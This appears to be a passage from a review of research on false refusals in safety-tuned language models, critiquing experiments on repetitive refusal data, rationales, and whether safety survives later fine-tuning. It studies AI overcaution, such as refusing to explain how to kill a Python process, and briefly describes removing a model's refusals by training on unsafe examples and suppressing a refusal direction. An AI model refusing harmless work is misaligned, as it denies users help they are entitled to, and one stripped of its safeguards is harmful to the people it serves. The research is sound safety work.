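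| Control | 12.05 (12.18) | 17.02 (17.25) | 18.28 (18.43) | 0.753 (0.767) | 0.205 (0.338) | 0.716 (0.759) |

For responses alone, all three safety corpora score below the control on all six measures, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The abstract gives a token entropy of 9.18 and a distinct 2-gram rate of 0.048 for "safety data", but both figures are for WildJailbreak alone. The introduction presents almost the same figures as averages over the three corpora, whose actual averages are 10.1 and 0.10. By distinct 2-grams, the typical safety corpus is about half as varied as the control, not about a quarter as varied, as the abstract's figure would imply. WildGuardMix's token entropy is within one bit of the control's.

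WildJailbreak is the most repetitive corpus by token entropy and distinct 2-grams, the Tülu 3 safety data by distinct 3-grams, and WildGuardMix by MSTTR. WildJailbreak is the least repetitive of the three by MSTTR, which could happen if its responses vary their words within a passage but reuse the same phrases across responses.

The values in parentheses support the point that prompts can hide repetitive responses. With prompts included, WildGuardMix has higher token entropy than the control, and the distinct 2-gram rate of the Tülu 3 safety data more than doubles.

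Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the gap. Six of the control's fifteen most frequent 3-grams are Spanish, such as "por ejemplo,", while those of the safety corpora are all English or punctuation. Mixing languages enlarges the vocabulary, so some of the control's variety doesn't reflect how people or models answer questions. The corpora also contain similar numbers of responses but may differ in total tokens, and Liu and colleagues don't report average lengths. WildJailbreak's most frequent 3-grams include the asterisks that mark bold text, which suggests long, formatted replies. Long replies would lower its distinct 2-gram rate even if they were no more formulaic than those in the other corpora.

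"I'm sorry" occurs 5,062 times in the Tülu 3 safety data and 3,643 times in WildJailbreak, and it isn't among WildGuardMix's fifteen most common 3-grams. If these counts cover the full corpora, as the paper states, at most about one response in twenty contains the phrase. That also fits poorly with the picture of one apology repeated 100,000 times. Either the counts come from smaller samples, or much of the repetition is in other stock phrases, such as "it's important to" and "if you're".

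A more basic problem is that the 3-gram entropy is lower than the 2-gram entropy in two cases, WildGuardMix without prompts and the Tülu 3 safety data with prompts. This should be impossible for the same text, apart from tiny effects where responses end. Each 3-gram includes the 2-gram it starts with, so identifying the 3-gram takes at least as many bits.

The paper's definitions do not explain the anomaly. Its appendix defines the two quantities as $-\sum_i p_i(\log p_i)^2$ and $-\sum_i p_i(\log p_i)^3$ over single tokens. The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so with a token entropy of 12.05, the first quantity would be negative with a magnitude of at least 145, but the table lists 17.02. The printed values look like ordinary entropies of 2-grams and 3-grams, perhaps computed on different samples or with an error in the code. The other four measures are safer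 to rely on.

### Perplexity and the residual stream

Liu and colleagues also used the Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B models, which come from several stages of training, to measure the perplexity of safety and general responses. Safety responses had lower perplexity on average, but their perplexity varied more and had a longer tail of high values. Liu and colleagues interpret the low average as overconfidence in memorized refusal templates.

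Low perplexity on refusals does not by itself show that a model is overconfident about refusing. Repetitive text is easier to predict, so a model that had learned exactly when to refuse would also assign stock refusals a high probability. Overconfidence would appear as a high probability of refusal after harmless prompts, which this comparison does not measure. The finding also depends on whether perplexity is measured before or after safety training, since a stock refusal can be unlikely before training and very likely afterwards.

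Liu and colleagues next analyzed the model's internal state using the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They recorded this vector at the last token of each prompt, after every layer, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. They estimated that about three dimensions were needed to describe the vectors, so they compared models by the cosine of the angle between their third directions. The cosine is 1 when two models share the direction and 0 when their directions are perpendicular.

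A version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned only on safety data scored 0.84 against a shared reference, while versions trained on general data scored over 0.98, so safety data changed this direction more. But the safety examples differ from the general ones in topic, length and refusals as well as in repetitiveness, and any of these differences could be responsible.

The choice of the third direction is also a weakness. When two directions carry similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them or swap their order. Liu and colleagues checked the stability of the first direction by removing question marks from 450 prompts, and the results correlated above 0.98, but this check did not cover the third direction.

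### Raising the share of safety data

To link these measurements to behaviour, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures containing 0% to 100% safety data and tested them on XSTest's harmless prompts. The reported false refusal rate was 0.63 with no safety data, 0.84 at 40% and 0.97 at 100%. Over the same range, the similarity between the third direction and the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data fell from 1.0 to 0.75.

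The experiment varies the amount of safety data but not the diversity of the targets. Each added safety example replaces a general one, so the model is trained more on refusing and less on answering. At 100%, it is trained only on safety examples and would probably refuse almost everything even if no two target refusals were alike. The correlation between internal change and false refusals is no better evidence, since the share of safety data could drive both.

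The value at 0% is puzzling, because a base model fine-tuned without safety examples has little reason to refuse 63% of harmless questions. Even Llama 2 with its cautious system prompt fully refused only 38%. Some refusals may have remained in the general data, or the evaluation may have counted a small model's confused answers as refusals. The labels are another reason for doubt. The table gives these fractions as percentages and describes them as the "precision of rejecting benign prompts", while a later table, also headed "False Refusal", uses the opposite convention, where higher is better.

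It is hard to believe that the values are the share of harmless prompts the model answered, because a model trained only on safety data would then answer 97% of them. The 0.63 with no safety data would be unremarkable under that reading. The values also don't rise steadily with the share of safety data, falling from 0.86 at 50% to 0.81 at 70% before rising again. The table has no error bars, so it isn't clear whether that dip is noise.

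### A loss that rewards what it should penalize

Liu and colleagues argue that refusals have to be direct, unambiguous and legally defensible, so more varied data may not help much. They instead add a term to the training loss, which they call Variance Concentration Loss. The abstract describes it as penalizing variance that is too concentrated in a few directions of the residual stream. In simpler notation, the printed formula is

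$$\text{VCL}=-\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_k}{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_d}$$

where $v_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, counting from the largest, $d$ is the number of directions, and $k$ is a small number such as 2 or 4. The fraction is the share of variance in the top $k$ directions. Training adds this term, multiplied by a positive weight, to the usual loss and minimizes the total. If the top directions hold 90% of the variance, the term is −0.9, and if they hold 50% it is −0.5. Since −0.9 is lower, the formula rewards concentration.

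The text that introduces the formula also describes a loss that encourages variance to concentrate, so the minus sign may not be a misprint. The paper therefore describes its method in two opposite ways. If the experiments used the formula as printed, greater concentration accompanied fewer false refusals, which is evidence against the diagnosis that concentration causes them. If the minus sign is a misprint, the results agree with the diagnosis.

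The reported XSTest score, where higher is better, rose from 0.51 to 0.86 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.56 to 0.89 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores on tests of harmful requests also rose. The comparison doesn't include more varied responses, so at most it suggests that developers can reduce false refusals without changing the target responses.

### How deployed models open their refusals

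Zhang and colleagues measured repetition in the responses of safety-trained models rather than in their training data. They gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, to two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and counted how often each five-word opening occurred. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses to harmless instructions but over 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

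These counts put rough bounds on narrowness, which the rebound theory defines as the sum of squared frequencies. If half the responses share an opening, the sum is at least $0.5^2 = 0.25$, equivalent to at most four equally likely openings. The sum cannot exceed the largest frequency, so for harmless instructions it is at most about 0.01, equivalent to at least about 100 equally likely openings. The rebound theory requires roughly this kind of narrowness, but its calculations use the model's probabilities over possible responses to each prompt, whereas the counts pool responses to different prompts.

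Self-BLEU showed the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues set 0.5 as the boundary between diverse and collapsed responses, and responses to harmful instructions fell on the collapsed side. They chose 0.5 because it separated responses already known to be diverse from known refusals, so the clean separation isn't independent evidence. The difference in self-BLEU is still informative, but the prompts partly explain it. Harmful instructions all call for much the same response, while harmless ones call for recipes, letters and explanations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompts can't explain the collapse because both sets come from the same source, but sharing a source doesn't make the appropriate responses equally varied. A fairer control would be harmless prompts that also call for one kind of reply, such as requests for information that the model doesn't have.

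A model that gives repetitive responses can produce repetitive training targets when developers use it to write data for another model. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to analyse why requests were harmful and respond accordingly, but 93.9% of its responses still opened with a conventional refusal phrase. The responses averaged 36 words. The researchers then weakened the model's tendency to refuse by briefly training it on 100 unsafe examples and suppressing an internal direction associated with refusal. Only 0.21% of the new responses opened with a refusal phrase, but the responses were also longer, averaging 117 words, so length is again a possible confounder.

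### Sampling refusals from a list

Some developers try to prevent uniformity by drawing refusals from a list. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, which studies how to choose jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) for fine-tuning. For every harmful prompt, they picked one of 20 refusals at random "to avoid overfitting to any single refusal pattern". Both of their methods for choosing prompts used the same list, and they did not train a model on a single refusal for comparison, so their results can't show whether the variety helped.

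The list is also less varied than its length suggests. Choosing among 20 equally likely refusals gives 4.3 bits of entropy, none of it related to the prompt. Seventeen of the 20 begin with "I" or "I'm", and the other three with "That" or "That's". If contractions are split, as they were in the count of Huang and colleagues' ten refusals, the squared first-word frequencies sum to $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. This is equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely first words, compared with 2.4 for those ten refusals. Because the openings vary so little, the rebound theory predicts that this list would do little more for safety retention than a single fixed refusal.

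## Experiments on false refusals: changing only the response

Kim and Kim made several comparisons of the kind missing from Kang and colleagues' study. They trained copies of the same models on the same prompts and changed only the safe responses, by rewording, moving or removing the refusal statement, or by making the rationale more specific. They then measured how often each model answered harmless questions that look harmful.

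### One set of prompts, many sets of responses

The harmful prompts come from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of how much safety data a model needs. The study started with 2,000 questions that hired workers had used to provoke a chat model. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones made LLaMA 7B substantially less harmful, but with all 2,000, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The experiment varied the number of safety examples but not the form of the responses.

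Kim and Kim took 256 safety examples from this dataset and added 1,024 ordinary pairs from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large chat model from Meta, rewrote every safe response in a standard form, with one refusal statement followed by a rationale of at least two sentences. This changed the data little, since 222 of 256 sampled responses already had roughly that form. The model then produced the other versions by cutting, moving or lightly editing parts of the standard one. The versions therefore differ less in quality than stock refusals would differ from explanations by a stronger model.

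Each version was used to fine-tune four base models not previously trained as chat assistants: Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All training runs made ten passes over the 1,280 examples with the same settings. In the tests, the models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token.

### How the judge counts an apology

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also judged the results, under two different rules. For harmful prompts, any attempt to give the requested information counts as compliance. For harmless prompts, any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution counts as a refusal, even if a full answer follows. Kim and Kim therefore count one model's answer about how to shoot a goal in football as a refusal, because it apologized for having no physical abilities before giving shooting tips.

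This choice can change the scores a great deal. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its compliance rate is therefore 62% if partial refusals count as compliance and 40% if they don't. A model trained to open with an apology will probably give more partial refusals than a model that never saw such an opening in training, so counting them as refusals is likely to exaggerate the difference between the two models.

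The human check of the judge doesn't remove this worry. Five graduate students labelled 550 responses, and their labels agreed well with the judge's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But all 550 came from the Llama model trained on rationales alone, whose safety examples contained no apologies. The students' instructions also lacked the rule that any disclaimer makes a response a refusal. Only one student read each response, so the check doesn't measure how often people would disagree with each other.

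Other work suggests that they would disagree mostly about partial answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 90% to 95% of responses to XSTest, and the disputed responses included requests for clarification and offers of partial help. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of AI judges with human readers on 50 responses. The panel made five errors, each time calling a response a refusal when most of the readers did not.

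GPT-5.1 gave nearly the same scores as the original judge in Kim and Kim's experiment, so the results don't depend on which of these models does the judging. Both models applied the same rules, however, so the results could still depend on the rules.

### From stock apologies to specific reasons

The table shows the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that each model answered after training on different versions of the responses.

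| Safe responses in training | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then rationale | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Generic rationale | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Rationale as first written | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
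| Request-specific rationale | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The fifteen statements test surface diversity. Kim and Kim wrote them by hand in several tones, from "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request" to "That's not something I can provide guidance on". Using the statements raised Llama's compliance from 0.39 to 0.55, half the improvement that came from deleting the statement. Mistral gained 0.14, Qwen 0.06 and Gemma nothing.

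Mistral improved on the safe prompts, but its compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench also rose from 1% to 10%, so it may have become less likely to refuse anything. Gemma's compliance with the harmful requests rose from 1% to 6%, with no improvement on the safe prompts. If the information argument is right, rewording refusals should not help. Gemma's result fits that prediction, but Llama's is evidence against it.

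Greedy decoding could explain part of Llama's gain. Suppose a model is 60% likely to refuse a harmless question. If every refusal starts with the same word, that word has a probability of 0.6 and the model refuses. If refusals start with six equally likely words, each has a probability of 0.1, and the model answers if any helpful opening is more likely than that, even though its overall tendency to refuse is the same. Sampling many responses to each prompt would show whether this happened.

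The refusals in the supposedly fixed condition already varied, because the editing instructions told the model to keep the exact wording of existing refusal statements, which GPT-3.5-turbo had produced. One of them, for example, specifically declines to give instructions on putting a fork in the microwave. The test therefore compares moderate variety with more deliberate variety, and no condition repeats an identical refusal 256 times.

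The prefix "Thank you for asking!" never varies and contains no refusal, but models trained with it still answered far fewer safe prompts than models trained on the rationale alone. The dataset's description implies that only the safety responses had the prefix, since each modified response is the prefix "followed by the original rationale", and ordinary answers have no such rationale. If so, the phrase indicates a harmful prompt in training at least as reliably as "I'm sorry" does. When one such model was asked about a cracked pipe, it thanked the user, called pipes potentially dangerous and recommended a plumber.

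This result shows that the judge's strictness can't explain the whole pattern, because a thank-you is not a disclaimer. It also suggests that a repeated opening can cause false refusals regardless of its content, as long as it appears only in safety responses. Adding the same phrase to the ordinary answers would test this directly, because the phrase would then no longer distinguish them from safety responses.

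Comparing generic and request-specific rationales shows the effect of prompt-grounded diversity. As in the pair about counterfeit money, the two versions differ in little except whether they name the requested action. Naming it raised scores by 0.12 to 0.14 on XSTest for every model, and by 0.06 to 0.17 on OKTest, which is good evidence for the prediction that naming the request helps. But the generic rationales already scored 0.22 above the responses that opened with a refusal statement, so removing the stock opening mattered more than making the reasons specific.

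Kim and Kim did not shuffle the specific rationales among the prompts, so their results don't rule out that concrete language helps even when it doesn't match the request.

### Refusals without reasons

More diverse responses do not always lead to fewer false refusals. Refusal statements with no rationale are the least varied responses of all, yet Llama answered 48% of the safe prompts after training on them, compared with 39% when each statement came with a varied, relevant rationale.

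This result was not consistent across Kim and Kim's other experiments. In tests of eight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the statement alone did better on XSTest in four and worse in four. The ranking also changed for Llama as they increased the number of safety examples.

| Safety examples | Statement alone | Statement, then rationale | Rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
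| 512 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

With 2,048 examples, the statement alone gave the lowest compliance in all four of the main models, so the odd result at 256 may be due to the small amount of training text. A statement averages 89 characters, compared with 457 for a statement with its rationale, so training on statements alone computes the loss on far fewer tokens per example. However, Llama complied with only 24% of the safe prompts after training on 1,024 statements alone (about 91,000 characters), compared with 39% after training on 256 statements with rationales (about 117,000 characters). The larger dataset also has more prompts and takes more training steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

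The last column can be compared with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, who raised the share of safety data without varying the form of the responses. Here, safety examples ended up outnumbering ordinary ones two to one, yet Llama's compliance barely changed when the responses contained only rationales. Compliance fell by 0.07 to 0.11 in the other three models. Much of the damage from adding safety data thus seems to depend on the form of the responses.

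### Where the refusal comes in the response

Moving the refusal statement doesn't change a response's length or content, so neither can explain the results of Kim and Kim's position test.

| Position of the statement | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Middle | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| End | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Every model answered more of the safe XSTest prompts when the statement came later, and compliance with harmful requests stayed at 4% or lower. The prediction that a later refusal reduces false refusals therefore held in these models.

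All four models still scored lower with a late statement than with no statement. Part of this difference may come from the judge, which would count a helpful answer as a refusal if it ended with a habitual apology.

Researchers studying jailbreaks had already looked at where in a response the model refuses. Safety examples nearly always refuse at the start, so a model gets little practice in stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. One remedy is to train it to refuse at any point in a response. That training is meant to make models refuse more reliably, whereas moving the statement in these experiments reduces false refusals.

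*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary pairs and 200 safety pairs. In one version of the safety data, a short reflection on what the user is asking came before a standard refusal, and in the other the refusal stood alone. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts rose from 0.64 to 0.96, while its compliance with the unsafe ones stayed at zero. Reflections that the base models wrote themselves also helped, but less.

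These reflections change length, content and position at once, so the gain can't be attributed to position alone. The fine-tuned model also writes a reflection before it answers a sensitive question, which gives it a chance to interpret the question. When asked how to kill a Python process, one of the smaller models first wrote that this was a programming operation and then suggested commands. The experiment still shows that a standard refusal doesn't have to cause many false refusals if the text before it depends on the request.

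Si and colleagues also varied the share of safety responses that included reflections, using steps of 10%, and false refusals fell as the share rose. At 50%, the model advised against killing the process but still tried to help. They used both string matching and human evaluation. String matching that only looks for stock apologies would probably count that reply as full compliance.

### Attaching refusals to one word

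Kim and Kim also tested whether responses can turn a particular word into a trigger for refusal. They took 256 harmful prompts, each containing one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and used the same prompts to build five datasets, one for each word. In each dataset, the roughly 51 responses to prompts containing that word opened with a refusal statement, and the rest contained only rationales. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions for each word. The table shows Llama's compliance. The middle column averages the four models whose refusal statements were paired with other words.

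| Word in the question | No refusal statements | Statements with other words | Statements with this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| kill | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| money | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| steal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| shoot | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Compliance was lowest when the statements matched the word in the question, for all five words in all four models, apart from two ties. The effect is modest, with compliance an average of about 0.11 lower than in the middle column across the twenty cases, or five or six questions out of 50.

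The results for "money" show why the middle column is the better baseline. In Llama, compliance on questions about money was 0.60 after training without refusal statements and 0.36 after training that attached them to "money". But it also fell to 0.42 in every other Llama variant, including the one that attached the statements only to "shoot". Most of the drop therefore came from adding refusal statements anywhere, and only 0.06, or three questions, came from pairing them with "money". Compliance on these questions also fell in every Gemma and Qwen variant and in three of the five Mistral variants. In Llama and Qwen, questions about money had the lowest compliance even without refusal statements, so perhaps they were already close to the point where the models refuse.

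This experiment is the most direct evidence that responses contribute to the shortcut. "Kill" appeared in the same harmful prompts every time, but how strongly it discouraged the model from answering depended on how the paired responses began. The experiment also shows that the effect can spread well beyond the chosen word.

### First tokens and deleted words

Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token of the fine-tuned models' responses. On harmful AdvBench prompts, Llama's entropy averaged 0.04 nats after training with refusal statements and 1.11 after training on rationales alone, equivalent to about one and three equally likely first tokens. On XSTest's safe prompts, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84. On ordinary instructions they were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.76. The other three models showed the same pattern.

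Low entropy on harmful prompts confirms only that the targets' uniform openings carry over to the outputs. Like low perplexity on refusals, it doesn't show that a model relies on a shortcut. The entropy of 0.25 on safe prompts also limits how much greedy decoding can explain, because it means that the model usually gave one first word a high probability, and that refusing and answering were rarely about equally likely.

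The attribution analysis replaced one prompt token at a time with the average representation of a blank space and measured how much the entropy of the first response token changed. People inspected the results for 79 XSTest prompts and sorted them by the kind of word that mattered most. For Llama trained on rationales alone, the most important word was a meaningful part of the request in 78 cases. For Llama trained with refusal statements, it was a risky word in 48 cases, an uninformative one in 24 and a meaningful one in seven. Results on 74 OKTest prompts were similar.

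These striking numbers partly reflect the false refusals themselves. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, removing "kill" will naturally affect the first word of its response. The effect should be smaller in a model that answers the question. The sorting also depends on human judgment about which words are meaningful, and Kim and Kim report it only for Llama.

### Length and worked examples

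Rationales are about four times as long as refusal statements, so Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with only the first sentence of each rationale. These responses averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 characters of a refusal statement.

| Safe responses in training | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone (89 characters) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| First sentence of rationale (98) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
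| Full rationale (361) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The single sentence worked about as well as the full rationale, so length can't explain why rationales produce fewer false refusals than statements. This makes the experiment stronger than most comparisons of short and long refusals. Perplexity could still explain the difference, because nobody measured how probable each version was under the base models.

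Adding "Let's think step by step." to each prompt at test time changed Llama's scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, so it was no substitute for training on better responses. Si and colleagues had more success with released chat models. When they asked Llama-2-7B to give an explanation first, its compliance with safe XSTest prompts rose from 0.84 to 0.94. The chat models had much more instruction training and may have been better at following such a request.

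The same pattern appears without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt containing five worked examples, three of which responded to harmful requests. When those three responses contained only rationales, Llama answered 81% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 52% when refusal statements preceded the rationales and 58% when the responses contained only refusal statements. Mistral and Gemma also did best with rationales alone. No parameters change in this setting, so these false refusals can't come from a shortcut learned in fine-tuning. A simpler explanation for part of both results may be that a model that has seen refusals in a set form reuses that form for requests that look similar.

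### Compliance with harmful requests

Training on rationales alone may have made the models slightly less safe than training on refusal statements as well. On AdvBench, models trained on rationales alone complied with 0% to 4% of requests, and those also trained on refusal statements complied with 1% to 2%. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, the ranges were 3% to 6% and 0% to 3%, respectively. Request-specific rationales raised compliance on that set to between 5% and 8%. The loss of safety was larger in some of the experiments with more data. With 512 safety examples, Mistral complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct requests after training on rationales alone, compared with 3% after training on statements and rationales.

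The difference was smaller when GPT-5.1 graded compliance. By this measure, the models in the main experiment complied with at most 2% of MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on rationales alone.

Direct requests are the easiest to refuse, so Kim and Kim also used four harder test sets, some of which disguise the request. The table shows average compliance across these four sets, where lower is safer.

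| Safe responses in training | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Statement, then rationale | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Rationale alone | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Removing the statement made no clear difference here, but removing the rationale made three of the four models less safe. Bare refusals did worse than rationales on harmless questions, and in most models they also gave less protection against difficult harmful ones.

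The training conditions had uneven effects on other abilities. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 82% after training on statements alone, 76% with both parts and 69% with rationales alone. Gemma did best with rationales alone, scoring 65%, compared with 58% and 59% in the other two conditions. Kim and Kim call the overall differences negligible, and they are small when averaged over six benchmarks. But differences this large, in opposite directions for the two models, suggest that individual training runs vary a good deal.

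The smaller differences in refusals are uncertain because the tables give one score per condition, without repeated runs, and the number of test prompts is limited. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, chance could produce a gap of up to about 0.09 on XSTest between equally good models. Llama's improvement from 0.39 to 0.44 with the neutral prefix is within that range, and its increase from 0.39 to 0.48 with the statement alone is at the edge. The advantage of rationales is far larger and appears in every model tested, including Llama-3.1-70B (0.75 against 0.50 with statements and rationales) and Qwen2.5-72B (0.79 against 0.42).

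The amount and kind of training are thus a greater limitation than model size. Each model in the main experiment was trained to be a safe assistant on 1,280 examples, a fifth of them about safety. Developers use much more data, often including harmless prompts with alarming words, and usually add preference training. In the same evaluation, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 85% of the safe XSTest prompts, more than any experimental version of that model, and complied with 7% of the AdvBench prompts. Kim and Kim could not tell how its training produced that balance, because Meta has not published the data.

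## Experiments on whether safety survives later fine-tuning

Kim and Kim tested their models as soon as safety training ended, so they did not measure whether safe behaviour survives later fine-tuning. To find out whether uniform targets make safe behaviour fragile, researchers have to train the models further, for example to summarize conversations or write database queries, and compare how fast each model loses that behaviour.

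### One refusal, ten refusals and ten styles

Huang and colleagues ran this test to check their rebound theory. They wrote four sets of safe responses to the same prompts, which came from HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful instructions:

- The first set used "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" for every prompt.
- The second set drew at random from the ten stock refusals described earlier.
- The third set contained safe responses by Qwen3-8B, an open chat model.
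- The fourth set contained the same responses after Qwen3-8B had rewritten them in ten styles, including playful, poetic and technical.

After a short round of ordinary instruction training, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set. In a second stage, they trained the models on either unsafe responses or ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They used a safety classifier to judge the outputs and repeated every run with three random seeds.

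Models trained on more varied responses became safer in the first stage and lost safety more slowly in the second. The loss was slower even when models were compared at the same level of safety, so a safer start can't explain it. The pattern held for both models and both kinds of later data. Huang and colleagues plot these results without tabulating them, so it's hard to say how large the differences are.

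Going from one stock refusal to ten changes only the wording. Going from stock refusals to Qwen's responses also adds length, reasons and details of the request, so an improvement there is weak evidence about variety. Only the step from Qwen's responses to the rewritten ones tests style, because the content stays roughly the same. But a dramatic rewrite may be longer than the original, and the paper doesn't specify whether Qwen rewrote each response in one style or in all ten. If it used all ten, the fourth set also contains many more distinct examples. Despite these limits, the last step is the best evidence that surface diversity alone makes safety last longer.

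The first-stage result fits the theory less well. In the theory's simple version, narrow targets speed up both learning and forgetting but don't lower the level of safety that a model finally reaches, whereas here the narrower sets did lead to lower levels. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a stronger rebound force, but narrow targets may have some other disadvantage, such as giving the model very little text to learn from.

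The experiment tested the models on the same HEx-PHI prompts they had trained on, so it measures how fast models forget responses to familiar prompts. It doesn't show whether varied targets protect them on new ones. Alpaca is also a questionable choice of unrelated data, because the models had already trained on it in the initial round, and Huang and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that models relearn familiar data faster. This applies to all four sets, so it probably doesn't change their ranking, but it means the second stage doesn't isolate the rebound force.

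### Learning a refusal like any other fixed sentence

Zhang and colleagues explain fragile safety differently. They describe a stock refusal as an "outlier mode", a narrow response to which the original model assigns low probability and which hardly depends on the request. If they are right, learning to refuse should closely resemble learning to produce any fixed sentence.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on a mixture of harmful and ordinary instructions. They paired the harmful ones with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a response tailored to each prompt. They then measured how closely the model's outputs matched the targets using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. With either fixed response, the score was nearly perfect within about 100 training steps, on new harmful prompts as well as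 those in the training data. It stayed much lower with tailored responses.

The low score for tailored responses means little, since a good response to a new prompt can use quite different words from the target. But the model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast, which suggests that it mainly learned when to produce a certain string, and that the string's meaning made little difference. The test didn't include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it can't show whether the model relied on a shortcut to decide when to produce the string.

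Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients that different targets produce in the output layer of Llama-3-8B. A gradient determines the direction and size of the parameter update. The cosine measures how closely each gradient's direction matches that of the gradient for the fixed refusal.

| Target | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
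| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Tailored response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The third target gives a reason but is the same for every prompt. Its gradient is less than half as large as the plain refusal's but over three times as large as the tailored response's. Adding a fixed explanation therefore accounts for only part of the difference between the plain refusal and the tailored response.

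Length could account for much of the rest. The loss is an average over tokens, so if the gradients of different tokens point in unrelated directions, the averaged gradient shrinks as the target gets longer. Under that assumption, a target sixteen times as long would have a gradient a quarter of the size. The measurements also come from only four prompts. It would have been more useful to test whether safety lasts after training on the fixed explanation, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

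### Harmful responses before and after later training

The main comparison used three base models, each trained on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with a different collection of harmful prompts for each model. For the harmful prompts, the "stock" targets were refusals drawn at random from a list. The "original" targets were the usual responses of an instruction-tuned version of the same model, and the "tailored" targets came from asking such a model to analyse why the request was harmful. The models were then trained on 10,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions.

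The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that received a harmful response, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the number of safe responses after later training as a percentage of the number before it.

| Model | Targets | Before | After | Increase | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 | 50 |
| | Original | 46.5 | 63.8 | 17.3 | 68 |
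| | Tailored | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 | 18 |
| | Original | 18.3 | 73.2 | 54.9 | 33 |
| | Tailored | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 | 35 |
| | Original | 37.7 | 68.7 | 31.0 | 50 |
| | Tailored | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 | 61 |

Tailored targets gave the lowest final rate on every model, but not always because safety lasted better. On Qwen, the model trained on tailored targets lost 29.9 points, compared with 25.6 for the one trained on stock refusals, and it finished safer only because it started much safer. On both Qwen and Mistral, the model trained on the original responses lost the fewest points.

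Measuring lost safety in points favours models that had little safety to lose. Measured by the proportion of safety kept, stock refusals did worst on all three models, while the original and tailored responses each came first once and tied on Mistral. These results are fairly strong evidence against stock refusals, but weaker evidence for tailored analyses over a chat model's usual responses.

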